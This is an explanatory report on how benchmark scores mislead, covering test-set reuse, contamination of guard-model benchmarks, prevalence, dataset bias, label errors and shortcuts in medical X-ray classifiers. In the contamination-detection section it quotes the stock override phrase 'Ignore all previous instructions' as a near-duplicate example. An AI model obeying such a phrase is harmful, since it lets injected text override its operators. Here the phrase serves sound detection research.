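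Every model scored lower on the new test sets, by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 points on ImageNet, where the best model fell from 82.9% to 72.2%. The order of the models hardly changed, and the better models' leads grew. On CIFAR-10 the new accuracy was roughly 1.69 times the old accuracy minus 72.7 points, so two models that had scored 95% and 90% would now score about 88% and 79%. On ImageNet the multiplier was 1.11, so leads grew less.

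A fall of 11 points looks like proof of adaptive overfitting, but it isn't. Let S be the old test set and S′ the new one, D and D′ the wider collections of images they represent, and L a model's error. Then

L_S − L_S′ = (L_S − L_D) + (L_D − L_D′) + (L_D′ − L_S′).

The first bracket is adaptive overfitting, and the second is the difference in difficulty between the two sources. The third is sampling error in the new set, which is about 1 percentage point at most with 10,000 images. For a single model, nobody can separate the first two.

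In a comparison of many models, newer models gained more on the new images than on the old ones. If adaptive overfitting were the main cause, they should have gained less on the new images, because they had more opportunity to adapt to the old test set.

Harder images could produce this pattern by themselves. Recht and colleagues illustrate it with a simple model in which a classifier of skill s is right on a share

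Φ((s − μ) / √(σ² + 1))

of the images, where μ is their average difficulty, σ is the spread in difficulty and Φ is the cumulative normal curve. Suppose the new CIFAR-10 images are simply harder by a fixed amount. The amount that takes the best model from 98.4% to its new score of 95.5% would take an older method from 85.6% to 73.0%, and that method actually scored 73.1%. If years of tuning had inflated the best model's score much more than the older method's, the best model should have lost more than this comparison predicts.

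Recht and colleagues also showed how much the choice of images matters. For ImageNet, at least ten online workers judged whether each candidate image belonged to its class. The researchers then built three test sets from the same pool and removed wrongly labelled images by hand.

| How they chose the images | Average share of workers who selected an image | Average change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
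| Matched to the shares in the original test set | 73% | −11.8 points |
| Share of at least 70% | 85% | −3.2 points |
| Highest shares in each class | 93% | +2.1 points |

The same models could therefore appear to have got worse or better since the original test, depending on how readily people recognised the pictures. Recognisability doesn't fully explain the main result, since the original images had an average share of 71%, close to that of the matched set on which accuracy fell by 11.8 points. Recht and colleagues could not say what made the matched images harder. They also note that their experiment could miss a form of overfitting that lowers every model's score by about the same amount.

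### Public and private scores on Kaggle

Competitions on the dataset-sharing site Kaggle provide a cleaner test for adaptive overfitting. Kaggle randomly divides each hidden test set into a public part and a private part. Teams see their public scores during the competition, and the private scores decide the winner. Neither part should be harder than the other, so a systematic gap between the two scores suggests adaptive overfitting, including the uniform kind that Recht and colleagues could not rule out.

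Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues (2019), in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, compared public and private scores in 120 competitions, each with at least 1,000 submissions. They looked most closely at the 34 scored by accuracy. In all but one of these, public and private accuracy rose together by nearly the same amount. The exception was a competition on robot sensors in which the public-private split was not properly random.

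Overfitting should be easiest to find among the submissions with the highest public scores, so Roelofs and colleagues examined the top 10% separately. Even there the gaps were generally small, about 1 point in the clearer cases. Two more competitions had large gaps, but one had a public test set of only 90 examples and the other had data from just seven people. (Recordings from one person resemble each other, so 4,000 of them can contain much less information than 4,000 independent cases.)

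The study did find traces of overfitting. Roelofs and colleagues calculated how often a random split would produce a gap as large as the one observed. In most of the biggest competitions, large gaps were more common than expected by chance, especially among the top submissions. But with hundreds of thousands of test examples, even a tiny gap is statistically significant. The calculation also doesn't account for the similarity between many submissions.

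Public scores can still mislead individual teams. *Machine Learning scientific competitions and datasets* (2020) describes a particle physics contest in which one team adjusted its settings semi-automatically to raise its public score. The team led the public leaderboard but finished eighth. The top ten teams had similar scores, so its fall in rank may reflect only a small difference. *Kaggle Chronicles* (2025), a review of 15 years of competitions, found that public and private scores still generally move together, though with considerable variance.

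### Why test sets have lasted so long

Mania and colleagues offer one explanation for these results. They compared 66 ImageNet classifiers and found that two models were both right or both wrong on 85% of images on average, compared with 62% if their errors had been independent. If two models behave alike on most images, a test set that happens to overstate one model's accuracy will usually overstate the other's by a similar amount, so testing the second model adds little risk of a misleading score.

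The size of this benefit depends on which calculation it is compared with. Researchers usually test ImageNet models on 50,000 images. For a test set of that size, Hoeffding's formula guarantees with 95% probability that about 550 models fixed in advance will all have scores within 1 point of their true accuracy. An exact calculation for models that are 75.6% accurate raises the number to 257,397, and allowing for the models' similarity multiplies that by about four, to roughly a million. Most of the increase from 550 therefore comes from using the exact calculation instead of Hoeffding's looser bound.

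Similarity between models also makes comparing them more precise. If two equally accurate models agree on 85% of 50,000 images, the difference in their measured scores has a standard error of √(0.15/50,000), or 0.17 points. If their errors were independent, it would be 0.27 points.

The figure of a million assumes that nobody chose a model in response to earlier scores. Mania and colleagues show that the bound can also be tightened when people do, if the possible models are similar enough. They examined an automated search for new designs on CIFAR-10, in which earlier results guide later choices. Randomly chosen designs from the search behaved alike on 97.5% of images. That much similarity raises the number of models that could safely be tested about tenfold, according to the calculation for models fixed in advance.

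Researchers' habits may also limit overfitting to the test set. Blum and Hardt suggest that people who use a test set only to check whether a new model clearly beats the old one are in effect running the Ladder themselves. Recht and colleagues add that standard training methods produce only a limited range of models, few of which could fit the quirks of a test set. Nobody has established how much each factor contributes.

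### Test items in the training data

These reassuring studies date from 2019 or earlier and mostly concern classifiers trained on the data that came with the benchmark. Many of today's classifiers, including most guard models, start from a language model already trained on much of the public web. If the test examples were online, that training data may include them, a problem called contamination. It can happen even if the developer tests the finished classifier only once.

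Sculley, Cukierski and colleagues argue in *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025) that contamination and other leaks have become the main problem, whereas overfitting from reuse was surprisingly minor. They wrote the paper at Kaggle, which has an interest in promoting competitions, but their experience there is relevant because every major language model they had tested showed detailed knowledge of what was in standard Kaggle test sets.

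The defences against adaptive overfitting don't work against contamination. The Ladder limits what developers learn from scores, but a contaminated model has been trained on the test examples themselves, and perhaps on their labels. Rankings may not stay stable either, because the test examples may be in only some models' training data.

*On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) shows how much training on test questions can raise scores. The researchers fine-tuned one copy of a language model on 15,000 clean examples and another on 10,000 clean examples plus three repetitions of six reasoning benchmarks, for a total of 13,735. The contaminated copy averaged 53.3% on those benchmarks, and the clean one averaged 42.5%. The contaminated copy also beat a copy trained on 1.2 million clean examples on two of the six, though its average was lower. The benchmarks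 tested mathematics and science, not classification. The effect would probably be smaller if a benchmark appeared once in a huge pretraining collection instead of directly in the fine-tuning data.

Guard models can also become contaminated during fine-tuning. *Baszta* (2026) describes a Polish safety classifier whose developers planned to test it on PL-Guard, a manually labelled Polish benchmark. Before calculating any scores, they compared the test prompts with their training data and found 899 of PL-Guard's 900 prompts there, along with 765 of the 900 in its adversarial version. Their training collection had incorporated both test sets, so they dropped both benchmarks. Without this check, they could have published a high score that mostly reflected memorization.

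*GuardNet* (2026) reports that protectai-v2, a widely used detector of attacks on language models, had an F1 of 1.000 on a benchmark that overlaps with public data and 0.000 on JBB-Behaviors, a set of 200 prompts it had not seen. The researchers interpret this as memorisation, which is plausible, but the JBB-Behaviors prompts are also of a different kind. They test whether a filter catches harmful content, and a detector built to recognise attack techniques might miss a plainly worded harmful request even if it had memorised nothing.

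*Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) tested ten guard models from seven organisations and reported a 57.2% drop in performance on prompts that did not come from public benchmarks. It suggests contamination as a possible cause, but as with the rebuilt ImageNet, the new prompts may simply have been harder. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to compare models that had seen the public prompts with otherwise similar models that had not.

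### How researchers look for contamination

If the training data are available, the simplest method is to search them for the test items. *Baszta* looked for exact matches, ignoring differences in capitalization and spacing. This is quick and rarely raises a false alarm, but it misses an item if even one word has changed.

Goehausen and Sousa (2026), in *GATE AI*, a company's evaluation of its own detector on 16 public benchmarks, also look for near-duplicates. They break each text into overlapping strings of five characters and calculate the Jaccard similarity of two texts:

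J = number of strings in both texts / number of strings in either text.

Goehausen and Sousa make this practical for large collections by using a fast approximation called MinHash, and they group texts whose similarity is about 0.8 or more. Short prompts can escape this check as well. "Ignore all previous instructions" has 28 such strings and "ignore all prior instructions" has 25. They share 18, so J = 18/35, or 0.51, although the two prompts mean the same thing. Goehausen and Sousa acknowledge that heavy paraphrasing, translation and encoding can defeat the method.

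The developer of a guard model usually can't search the pretraining data. Goehausen and Sousa consider it almost certain that well-known public sets of prompt attacks are in the pretraining data of any modern detector built on a large pretrained model, including their own. They infer this from how widely the sets are indexed online, not from a search of the data. The pretraining data may contain the prompts without their correct labels, and these studies don't measure how this exposure affects guard models' scores.

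Without the training data, researchers have to look for signs in the model's behaviour. One common sign is low perplexity, which measures how poorly a language model predicts a text:

perplexity = exp(−(1/T) Σ ln pₜ),

where T is the number of words or word pieces and pₜ is the probability the model gave to piece t before seeing it. A model that gives every piece a probability of one in four has a perplexity of 4. Unusually low perplexity on test items suggests that the model has seen them, but ordinary phrases are easy to predict too, so researchers need comparable unseen texts to judge what counts as unusual. The fragility of such detection methods is the main subject of the study that fine-tuned models on six benchmarks, so a clean result is weak reassurance.

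Sculley and colleagues therefore recommend treating a test as compromised once anyone has posted it online or sent it to a model over the internet. By that standard, every public guard-model benchmark is already compromised. The rule also means that other researchers can't repeat a test, because nobody may reuse it. Sculley and colleagues accept this because they value trustworthy results more than reproducible ones.

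## How a benchmark's sample and labels differ from real use

Even if developers keep a test set secret and use it only once, a guard model's score on it may be a poor predictor of how well the model will work at a bank. The bank's customers may write about topics missing from the test set, and a much smaller share of their messages may be harmful. The bank may also define "harmful" differently from the people who labelled the test set, and some of the labels will be wrong.

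### How common the positive cases are

Prevalence is the easiest of these differences to correct for. If π is the prevalence, TPR the true-positive rate and FPR the false-positive rate, then

precision = TPR × π / (TPR × π + FPR × (1 − π)).

If a detector catches 95% of harmful messages and wrongly flags 1% of safe ones, then on a balanced benchmark with 1,000 harmful and 1,000 safe messages, it flags 950 harmful and 10 safe ones. Its precision, the share of flagged messages that are harmful, is 99%. If only one message in a thousand is harmful, then out of 100,000 messages the same detector flags 95 of the 100 harmful ones, but also 999 of the 99,900 safe ones. Its precision falls to 95 / 1,094, or about 9%.

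The detector would need a false-positive rate of about 0.095% to reach even 50% precision at this prevalence. Many benchmarks are too small to measure such a low rate. The human-labeled ToxicChat test split has 2,491 safe prompts. A detector with that rate would raise two or three false alarms on them on average, and chance could double that number or bring it to zero.

Prevalence can also change which detector scores higher. Suppose a second detector catches 80% of harmful messages and flags 0.1% of safe ones. On the balanced benchmark its F1 is 88.8, below the first detector's 96.9. When one message in a thousand is harmful, the second detector scores 57.2 and the first scores 15.9.

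A bank that knows what share of its messages are harmful can redo this calculation for any published pair of rates. But the result is right only if both rates are the same on the bank's messages. If its harmful messages are subtler than the benchmark's, the detector will catch fewer of them.

### Can a classifier tell datasets apart?

A simple classifier can tell which popular dataset a picture came from more accurately than by guessing, which should be hard if the datasets are all fair samples of the same visual world. In *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias*, Torralba and Efros (2011) trained one with 1,000 images from each of twelve datasets. It identified the right dataset for 39% of new images, compared with 8% for guessing. Some of the datasets had different aims, such as showing whole scenes or single objects, so Torralba and Efros repeated the test with cropped pictures of cars from five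 datasets. The classifier was still right 61% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. Caltech-101 mostly showed cars from the side, ImageNet had many racing cars, and small objects often hid part of the car in LabelMe.

These differences made cars much harder to recognise. Torralba and Efros trained a car classifier on each of six datasets and tested each classifier on all six. They measured average precision, which summarises precision across all thresholds. The score averaged 53.4 when the training and test images came from the same dataset and 27.5 when they came from different ones. Every test set counts equally in both averages, so the fall can't be due to some test sets being harder than others.

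The results for a single training set are less clear. A classifier trained on the PASCAL VOC dataset lost only 7% on average when tested on other datasets, while one trained on Caltech-101 lost 73%. The PASCAL classifier may have learned more, since its training pictures show cars from unusual angles. But PASCAL was one of the harder test sets, which makes any loss on other datasets look smaller. When the task was to find people, the PASCAL classifier did better on the other datasets than on its own, largely because two of them were easy.

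Torralba and Efros suggest several causes of dataset bias, including how people choose and photograph subjects and how annotators apply a category. Another is the choice of negative examples, which for a car detector are pictures without cars. When they tested car detectors against negative examples from all six datasets, average precision fell by 16% to 20% on SUN09, LabelMe and PASCAL, though not on ImageNet or Caltech-101. A guard model's test set could have the same weakness. If its safe prompts are mostly small talk, the false-positive rate won't show how often the model wrongly flags prompts like a nurse's question about overdoses.

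Image collections have since grown from thousands of pictures to billions. Liu and He (2024), in *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias*, repeated the naming test on YFCC, which comes from Flickr, and on CC and DataComp, which pair images from the web with text. After training on a million images from each, a neural network named the right collection for 84.7% of new images. Guessing among the three would give 33.3%, and 20 machine learning researchers averaged 45.4%. Liu and He then took three random samples from YFCC alone and treated them as separate datasets. A network could memorise which sample each training image belonged to, as long as there weren't too many images, but it did no better than guessing on new ones, so the 84.7% reflects real differences between the collections.

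Those differences may come less from what the pictures show than from how people stored them. Saleknia and Sabokrou (2026), in *What Are We Really Measuring?*, point out that the collections hold images of different sizes, and that shrinking them all to one size leaves traces. In their tests, networks trained on the naming task assigned 75% to 83% of 1,000 meaningless computer-made textures to DataComp. The textures were 100 × 100 pixels, a size common in DataComp. Resizing every picture in two steps, which weakens the traces, cut accuracy on the real images from about 85% to about 70%.

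Saleknia and Sabokrou then sorted the images into three groups by content, without using the collections' names. The groups matched the collections for only 47% of images, so the researchers concluded that the collections differ far less in content than the naming test suggests. That conclusion may be too strong, because sorting into three groups finds only the largest divisions, such as people versus landscapes, and can miss subtler differences between collections. A simple classifier trained on the same content features, with the collections' names as labels, reached 67% accuracy, though traces of image size may have helped it.

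The naming test also can't show how much a difference between datasets would hurt a classifier's performance. Liu and He came closer to measuring this by training networks on one collection and testing them on others. The collections share no labels, so the networks learned to match altered copies of the same image, and Liu and He compared their losses (lower is better). On every collection, the network trained on that collection did best, but its lead varied greatly. On DataComp, the network trained on DataComp had a loss of 1.77, compared with 1.79 for one trained on LAION, which comes from the same web crawl, and 2.67 for one trained on YFCC.

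### Who, where and when

An overall score can hide a serious failure on people whom the sample mostly leaves out. If a group k makes up a share wₖ of the test set and the classifier's accuracy on it is aₖ, then

accuracy = Σ wₖaₖ.

The speech benchmark TIMIT, first released in 1988, has 630 speakers, of whom 578 are White and 26 are Black, according to *Datasets*. Most of the speakers worked for Texas Instruments, 70% were men, and the makers left recordings of people with foreign accents off the published disc. A system that failed on every Black speaker would lose only about 4 percentage points on TIMIT, but it would fail on most callers to a service used mainly by Black people.

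Some samples make a classifier look better on a disadvantaged group than it would be in practice. The task in the Adult dataset is to predict who earned more than $50,000 in US census data from 1994. Almost everyone labelled Black or female in these data earned less than that, so a classifier can score well on these groups by nearly always predicting a low income. *Datasets* reports that a standard model is right for 85% of people overall, 91% of Black people and nearly 93% of women. These figures don't show that the model can identify the Black people or women who earned more.

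Large image collections cover some countries far more than others. In *Where Do Images Come From?*, Basu, Bahl and colleagues (2026) studied English captions for pictures of 20 common things, such as houses and flags, in three collections, including LAION and DataComp. They used a language model to work out which country each caption referred to. The United States, the United Kingdom and Canada accounted for 48.0% of the images they could place, compared with 3.8% for all of Africa and 1.8% for South America. A country's share was strongly correlated with the size of its economy (0.82).

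These shares cover only images whose captions mention a place. People may be more likely to name the country when a picture shows somewhere they consider unusual, so the true distribution could be more or less uneven. The shares also depend heavily on the language of the captions. In LAION's Spanish captions, South America's share was 26.4%. Basu and colleagues also cite earlier studies that found too many pictures from North America and Europe in ImageNet and other well-known image datasets.

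Models tend to be less accurate on pictures from poorer places. Basu and colleagues cite work showing that CLIP and other popular models become less accurate as household income falls. *AI Sees Your Location, But With A Bias Toward The Wealthy World* (2025) found that models correctly identified where a photograph was taken 48.8% of the time for developed regions and 41.7% for less developed ones. Neither result proves that missing training images are the cause, since some places may be harder to recognise. Whatever the cause, a buyer in a poorer country has good reason to expect lower accuracy than the published score.

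Samples also become outdated. ImageNet's pictures date from 2012, and Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) warn in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* that they may no longer represent how some classes look. A classifier's score on old photographs is weak evidence of how well it recognizes products that have since changed shape. Samples of chatbot prompts may become outdated faster, because people keep inventing new ways to get around safeguards.

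### Company records and public tables

Benchmarks are usually hard to compare directly with real use because companies keep their data private. Kim, Schambach and colleagues had access to such data for *Exploring Differences Between Tabular Enterprise Data and Public Benchmarks* (2026) because they work at the business software company SAP. They compared 557 prediction tasks from areas such as sales and manufacturing with 276 tasks from public benchmarks. All the tasks use tables, in which each row is a case and each column a fact about it.

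The company tables contained much more text, including codes and names, while most public ones consisted mainly of numbers. The company tables also repeated values more often. Many of their tasks had more classes, with some far more common than others, and their data changed more between the training and test parts. The same number could also mean different things to different customers. Material "1000023" might be a turbine for one customer and a cardboard box for another.

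The ranking of models also changed. TabPFN-2.5 and TabICLv2, two recent models pretrained to handle new tables, did very well on the public tasks. On SAP's tasks, models developed with the public benchmarks in mind did worse than even a random forest, a much older method, with its default settings. ConTextTab, which is designed to read text in tables, did well on SAP's data but slightly less well on the public tasks. AutoGluon, which tries and combines many kinds of model, ranked about the same on both.

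SAP makes ConTextTab, and nobody outside the company can check the results on its private tables. The team also used each model's default data preparation, whereas a company's own analysts would probably convert the text into more useful columns first, which could help the models that did badly. Still, the random forest's result doesn't favour SAP's product, and models built around numbers could plausibly struggle with text-heavy tables. *STRABLE* (2026) is a partial public alternative that keeps the original text in tables from sources such as the World Bank. A company could use it to see how models handle text, although its tables won't contain SAP's codes.

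### When datasets define the same class differently

Developers define harm differently, as WildGuard's lower score on the OpenAI Moderation set suggested. If the annotators of two datasets would disagree about 10% of prompts, a filter that perfectly matched the first group's labels would be only 90% accurate by the second group's. More training on the first dataset couldn't close that gap.

Islam, Alam and Surdeanu (2026) compare three datasets in *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction*. They trained three versions of their guard model LR-Guard, a faster successor to ARBITER, from the same language model, one each on Aegis 2.0, WildGuardMix and ToxicChat. They then tested each version on all three datasets. The table shows F1 scores for unsafe prompts, averaged over three training runs.

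| Trained on | Tested on Aegis 2.0 | Tested on WildGuardMix | Tested on ToxicChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aegis 2.0 | **88.0** | 82.9 | 70.4 |
| WildGuardMix | 82.3 | **88.9** | 69.3 |
| ToxicChat | 79.4 | 73.8 | **83.7** |

Scores are comparable only within a column, because the test sets can differ in prevalence. In each column, the LR-Guard version trained on the matching dataset scores highest, by about 6 points on Aegis 2.0 and WildGuardMix and by 13 on ToxicChat. The version trained on the matching dataset also scores highest in every comparison the paper reports for ARBITER and for two sizes of LEG, an older guard model.

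A buyer who saw only the ToxicChat column would pick the third version, which scores worst of the three on both other datasets. The table can't show how much of this change in ranking is due to definitions, because the datasets also contain different kinds of prompts, and a model may do better on the kind it was trained on. Researchers would need to label the same prompts under each dataset's rules to separate the two effects.

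There is weak evidence that the labels matter. LR-Guard also picks out the words that make a prompt unsafe, and for this task it was trained on annotations that a single project had added to all three datasets. Here the version trained on the matching dataset no longer had a clear lead on Aegis 2.0 and scored lowest on ToxicChat, though it still scored highest on WildGuardMix. A common set of rules may have removed part of the advantage of training on the matching dataset. The evidence is weak because finding the unsafe words is a different task from judging the whole prompt.

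Object names can be ambiguous. ImageNet has separate classes for "laptop" and "notebook computer", and Volkov and colleagues had to decide whether a toy gun counts as a gun. Each ImageNet picture has one official label, usually taken from the search term that found it. If a picture shows a desk with a computer mouse and a keyboard, a classifier that answers "keyboard" can be marked wrong because somebody had searched for "mouse".

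### How many labels are wrong

Other labels are mistakes under any definition. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, searched for such labels in ten popular datasets of images, text and sound. For each example, they compared the probability a model gave the official label with the probability it gave the most likely alternative. If the official label looked much less likely, five online workers checked the example, though in two very large datasets they checked only a sample of such examples. About half of the labels they checked were wrong.

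Northcutt and colleagues estimated that on average at least 3.3% of labels were wrong in the benchmarks they studied, ranging from 0.15% in MNIST to 10% in QuickDraw, a collection of sketches. Their estimate for ImageNet was 5.8%, but it included only errors that a model had flagged. Experts also reviewed pictures the model had not flagged and found problems with 16% of them, which raised the ImageNet estimate to nearly 20%.

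Volkov and colleagues have since relabelled all 50,000 pictures in ImageNet's validation set, which researchers use as its test set. Seven trained annotators, helped by suggestions from models, drew a box around every object a viewer would notice at once. The team found that about 12% of the original labels were wrong. A third of the pictures showed objects from more than one class, and 3.8% showed nothing from any of the 1,000 classes.

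Most of the gap between 20% and 12% seems to come from different definitions of a label error. The earlier expert review counted a picture as an error if the official label was right but another label also fitted. Without those pictures, its results imply an error rate of about 9%. But careful annotators still disagree about individual pictures. In *Hard or Mislabeled?*, Guo (2026) compared the new labels with an earlier relabelling. The two agreed for only 86% of pictures on whether the original label was right.

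Even this many label errors mostly don't change the rankings. When Northcutt and colleagues corrected or removed the wrong labels they had found, the order of 34 ImageNet models hardly changed. But on just the pictures whose labels they had corrected, switching from the original labels to the corrected ones nearly reversed the order. NASNet fell from first to 29th, and ResNet-18 rose from last to first. Northcutt and colleagues suggest that larger models had learned to reproduce the annotators' typical mistakes, and that a smaller model may be the better choice where labels are poor.

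The method used to find the errors may exaggerate this reversal. A ResNet-50 flagged the ImageNet pictures and proposed new labels, which the workers then accepted or rejected. The ResNet-50 was therefore probably right on the corrected pictures, which favours similar models such as ResNet-18. The full relabelling, which did not depend on one model in this way, shows a milder effect. EVA-02, the most accurate of ten models, stayed first with almost the same score. The language model GPT-5.4 rose from 72.5% to 77.6%, so it trailed EVA-02 by 14 points instead of 19.

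GPT-5.4 and the two other general-purpose language models in the comparison gained 5 to 6 points from the new labels, while models trained on ImageNet's own labels gained at most 1.2. Knowledge of ImageNet's labelling habits had apparently raised scores on the original test, though it doesn't help identify what is in a picture. But some of the gain may come from how the images were relabelled. The annotators could see models' suggestions, including those of language models in a later round of checks, and Volkov and colleagues acknowledge that this may have influenced the annotators' choices.

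Wrong labels matter most in benchmarks made of difficult cases. Developers often build these by keeping only the examples that current models get wrong, which also keeps examples where the model is right and the label is wrong. Guo tested 66 classifiers on ImageNet and found 1,892 pictures that all of them got wrong. Of those that the annotators could settle, 61% had a wrong label, compared with 11.1% of all pictures. Only 11% were correctly labelled pictures of a single object, the kind a developer of a hard benchmark would want.

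Wrong labels also affect what researchers can conclude when many classifiers fail on the same case. They explained little of the agreement among the 13 models in *Trivial or impossible*, but those models all failed on 14.3% of the pictures, compared with 3.8% for Guo's 66 models. As a group of models grows, a larger share of the cases they all fail on have wrong labels, so some apparent blind spots are mistakes in the dataset.

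At least one published benchmark has this problem. ImageNet-Hard consists of pictures that CLIP misclassified under every crop tried. Guo found that 32% of the pictures taken from ImageNet had no correct accepted label. Correcting the labels changed the best model's score by only about a point and moved models in the top ten by at most two places. ImageNet-A, another collection of pictures that models get wrong, had a label error rate of about 10%, no worse than ImageNet itself. This may be because people selected clear pictures of single objects from those the models had failed on.

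### When a benchmark does represent its use

A benchmark represents a classifier's real use well if its examples were recently drawn at random from the cases the classifier will handle and labeled as the user would label them. ToxicChat came fairly close to this for the Vicuna demonstration in spring 2023, because its prompts came from that site's own visitors. It is a much weaker guide to what a bank's customers type in late 2026.

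Without labelling anything, the bank can check whether the benchmark's prompts resemble its customers' messages. Its engineers could mix the prompts and messages and train a classifier to tell them apart, as Liu and He did with pictures. If the classifier did no better than guessing on new examples, the prompts would probably be similar enough for the benchmark's error rates to be useful. If it did much better, the engineers would need to find out why, because it might be relying on a trivial difference such as punctuation. Neither result would show whether the benchmark's labels match the bank's idea of harm.

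To measure how the detector performs on the bank's own messages, its staff have to label some of them. Measuring precision takes fairly little labeling. With the detector from the earlier example, staff who reviewed 300 randomly chosen flagged messages would find about 26 harmful ones, enough to estimate the precision to within about 3 percentage points. Measuring how much the detector misses takes far more labeling. In 100,000 messages, it would miss five harmful ones, which staff would have to find among the almost 99,000 it had passed. Benchmark makers therefore have a good reason to include a far higher share of harmful examples than people meet in practice, even though users then have to correct for prevalence themselves.

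## Features that predict the label only inside the benchmark

A benchmark can differ from real use in many ways without much harm, unless the classifier learns to rely on one of the differences. A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label inside a benchmark but not in the target population. Shortcuts form easily when developers merge datasets, because examples from the same source share recognizable traits, such as a format or a typical length.

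### How a shortcut forms

Suppose a developer trains a guard model on 1,000 benign emails from an office archive and 1,000 malicious messages from a collection of attacks on chatbots. A subject line appears in 98% of the emails and 2% of the attacks. A demand for secret information, which is a genuine warning sign, appears in 80% of the attacks and 10% of the emails.

A classifier would be right 85% of the time using only the warning sign and 98% of the time using only the subject line, so training favors the subject line. A standard linear classifier would use both and weigh each by how much it changes the odds. If the two features are independent within each source, a missing subject line multiplies the odds that a message is malicious by 0.98/0.02, or 49, and a subject line divides them by 49. The warning sign multiplies the odds by only 0.8/0.1, or 8, and its absence divides them by 0.9/0.2,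 or 4.5.

The subject line therefore always determines the classification. The classifier would pass an attack sent by email, because the odds of malice would be 8/49, or about 1 to 6. It would flag a harmless chat message at odds of 49/4.5, or about 11 to 1. If a bank's customers typed into a chat window, the classifier would flag every message. Its same-source score would still be 98%, because the subject line predicts the label just as well in test messages from the same two sources.

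### Pneumonia at three hospitals

In an early demonstration, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained a neural network to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays from two hospital systems, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and Mount Sinai in New York (*Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*). They tested it on new X-rays from both systems and on 3,807 from a third, in Indiana. The pneumonia rate was 34.2% in the Mount Sinai images and 1.2% in the NIH ones. Most Mount Sinai patients were too ill to go to the radiology department, and the software that labelled their X-rays also counted possible cases.

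The network's AUROC was 0.931 on the NIH and Mount Sinai images combined and 0.815 in Indiana. But a rule that ignored the images and ranked patients only by hospital reached 0.861 on the combined test. AUROC measures ranking across pairs of one patient with pneumonia and one without, and in nearly three-quarters of these pairs the patient with pneumonia was at Mount Sinai and the other at NIH. Within a single hospital, where knowing the hospital doesn't help, the network scored only 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at NIH. The combined test had overstated how well the network read X-rays, so its lower score in Indiana probably doesn't mean that it read those X-rays worse.

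Zech and colleagues trained a network to identify which hospital an image came from, and it was right for more than 99.9% of the NIH and Mount Sinai images. Metal tokens that technicians use to mark the patient's left or right side helped, but most parts of an image were enough on their own. Another network distinguished images from Mount Sinai's inpatient wards from those taken in its emergency department without error. The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers.

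A network that can recognise the hospital may not use this to predict pneumonia. To test whether it does, Zech and colleagues built five training sets, each with 10,000 patients from each hospital system and an overall pneumonia rate of 5%. They varied only how the pneumonia cases were split between the two systems.

| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate at NIH | AUROC on new X-rays from both | AUROC in Indiana |
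|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The network did better on the combined test when the hospital was a stronger predictor of the disease. This is strong evidence that it used the hospital as a shortcut, since nothing else about the design changed. It is less certain that the shortcut also made the network worse in Indiana, because only 39 of the Indiana X-rays showed pneumonia and the margins of error for 0.732 and 0.641 overlap.

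### COVID-19 and the left-right marker

Early COVID-19 classifiers closely resembled the example of the two message sources. Developers had typically taken all their positive chest X-rays from one source and all their negative ones from another. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2021) rebuilt a dataset of this kind, with 408 positive images from scientific publications and websites and 112,120 negative ones from NIH. A network trained on these data lost half of its predictive performance on X-rays from hospitals around Valencia, Spain.

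The researchers checked other explanations for the drop. Simpler models did no better in Spain. They also considered whether the Spanish positives were harder to classify, since a patient can test positive for the virus and have normal-looking lungs, but the drop remained when they counted only images in which a radiologist had seen signs of COVID-19.

They then swapped the left-right markers between one positive and one negative X-ray, leaving the lungs untouched. The network's predicted odds of COVID-19 fell by a factor of about 280 for the positive image and rose by a factor of about a million for the negative one. Swapping random patches of the same size rarely had as large an effect. These figures come from a single pair of images, but the test shows directly that an irrelevant mark could influence the network's prediction.

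Choosing more similar sources didn't solve the problem. Networks trained on positive and negative X-rays from the same Spanish region also did well on new images from those collections but badly on the dataset that combined published images with NIH ones. Even within this region, the positives came from several hospitals and the negatives from only one, and the two collections covered different periods.

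A good score at a new hospital doesn't rule out shortcuts, as DeGrave and colleagues warn. If men made up more of the positive cases at both hospitals, a network that recognised men would do better than chance at both. Age could be a similar shortcut. *RoentMod* (2026), which describes a tool for editing X-rays to expose shortcuts, notes that networks can estimate age and that enlarged hearts are more common in older adults. Some shortcuts come from medical practice. DeGrave (2024), in *Auditing the Reasoning Processes of Medical-Image AI*, describes systems that recognised a collapsed lung by the chest drain. Doctors insert the drain after diagnosing the collapse, so such a system could do well at many hospitals and still miss the untreated patients who need a diagnosis.

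Careful data collection seems to help prevent shortcuts. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* (2023) tested four COVID-19 datasets for particular shortcuts. In COVIDx, which computer scientists had assembled, differences in sharpness and contrast were enough to separate positive from negative images. Three datasets curated by medical professionals had no such differences, though they may have other shortcuts the study didn't test for.

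### Newer tests at other hospitals

Medical classifiers tend to score lower on data from outside the dataset they were trained on. *External Validation of Deep Learning Algorithms for Radiologic Diagnosis* reviewed 86 algorithms and found that 70 did worse on outside data, 21 of them by at least 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1.

Rafferty and Rajan (2025), in *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence*, trained seven kinds of neural network on each of four large public X-ray datasets and tested them on all four. F1 and average precision were substantially lower on datasets that a network had not trained on. Another network identified an X-ray's source dataset almost perfectly, even though Rafferty and Rajan had kept only X-rays taken from the same angle. Shortcuts may account for only part of the lower scores, because F1 and average precision also depend on prevalence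 and the datasets were not all labeled in the same way.

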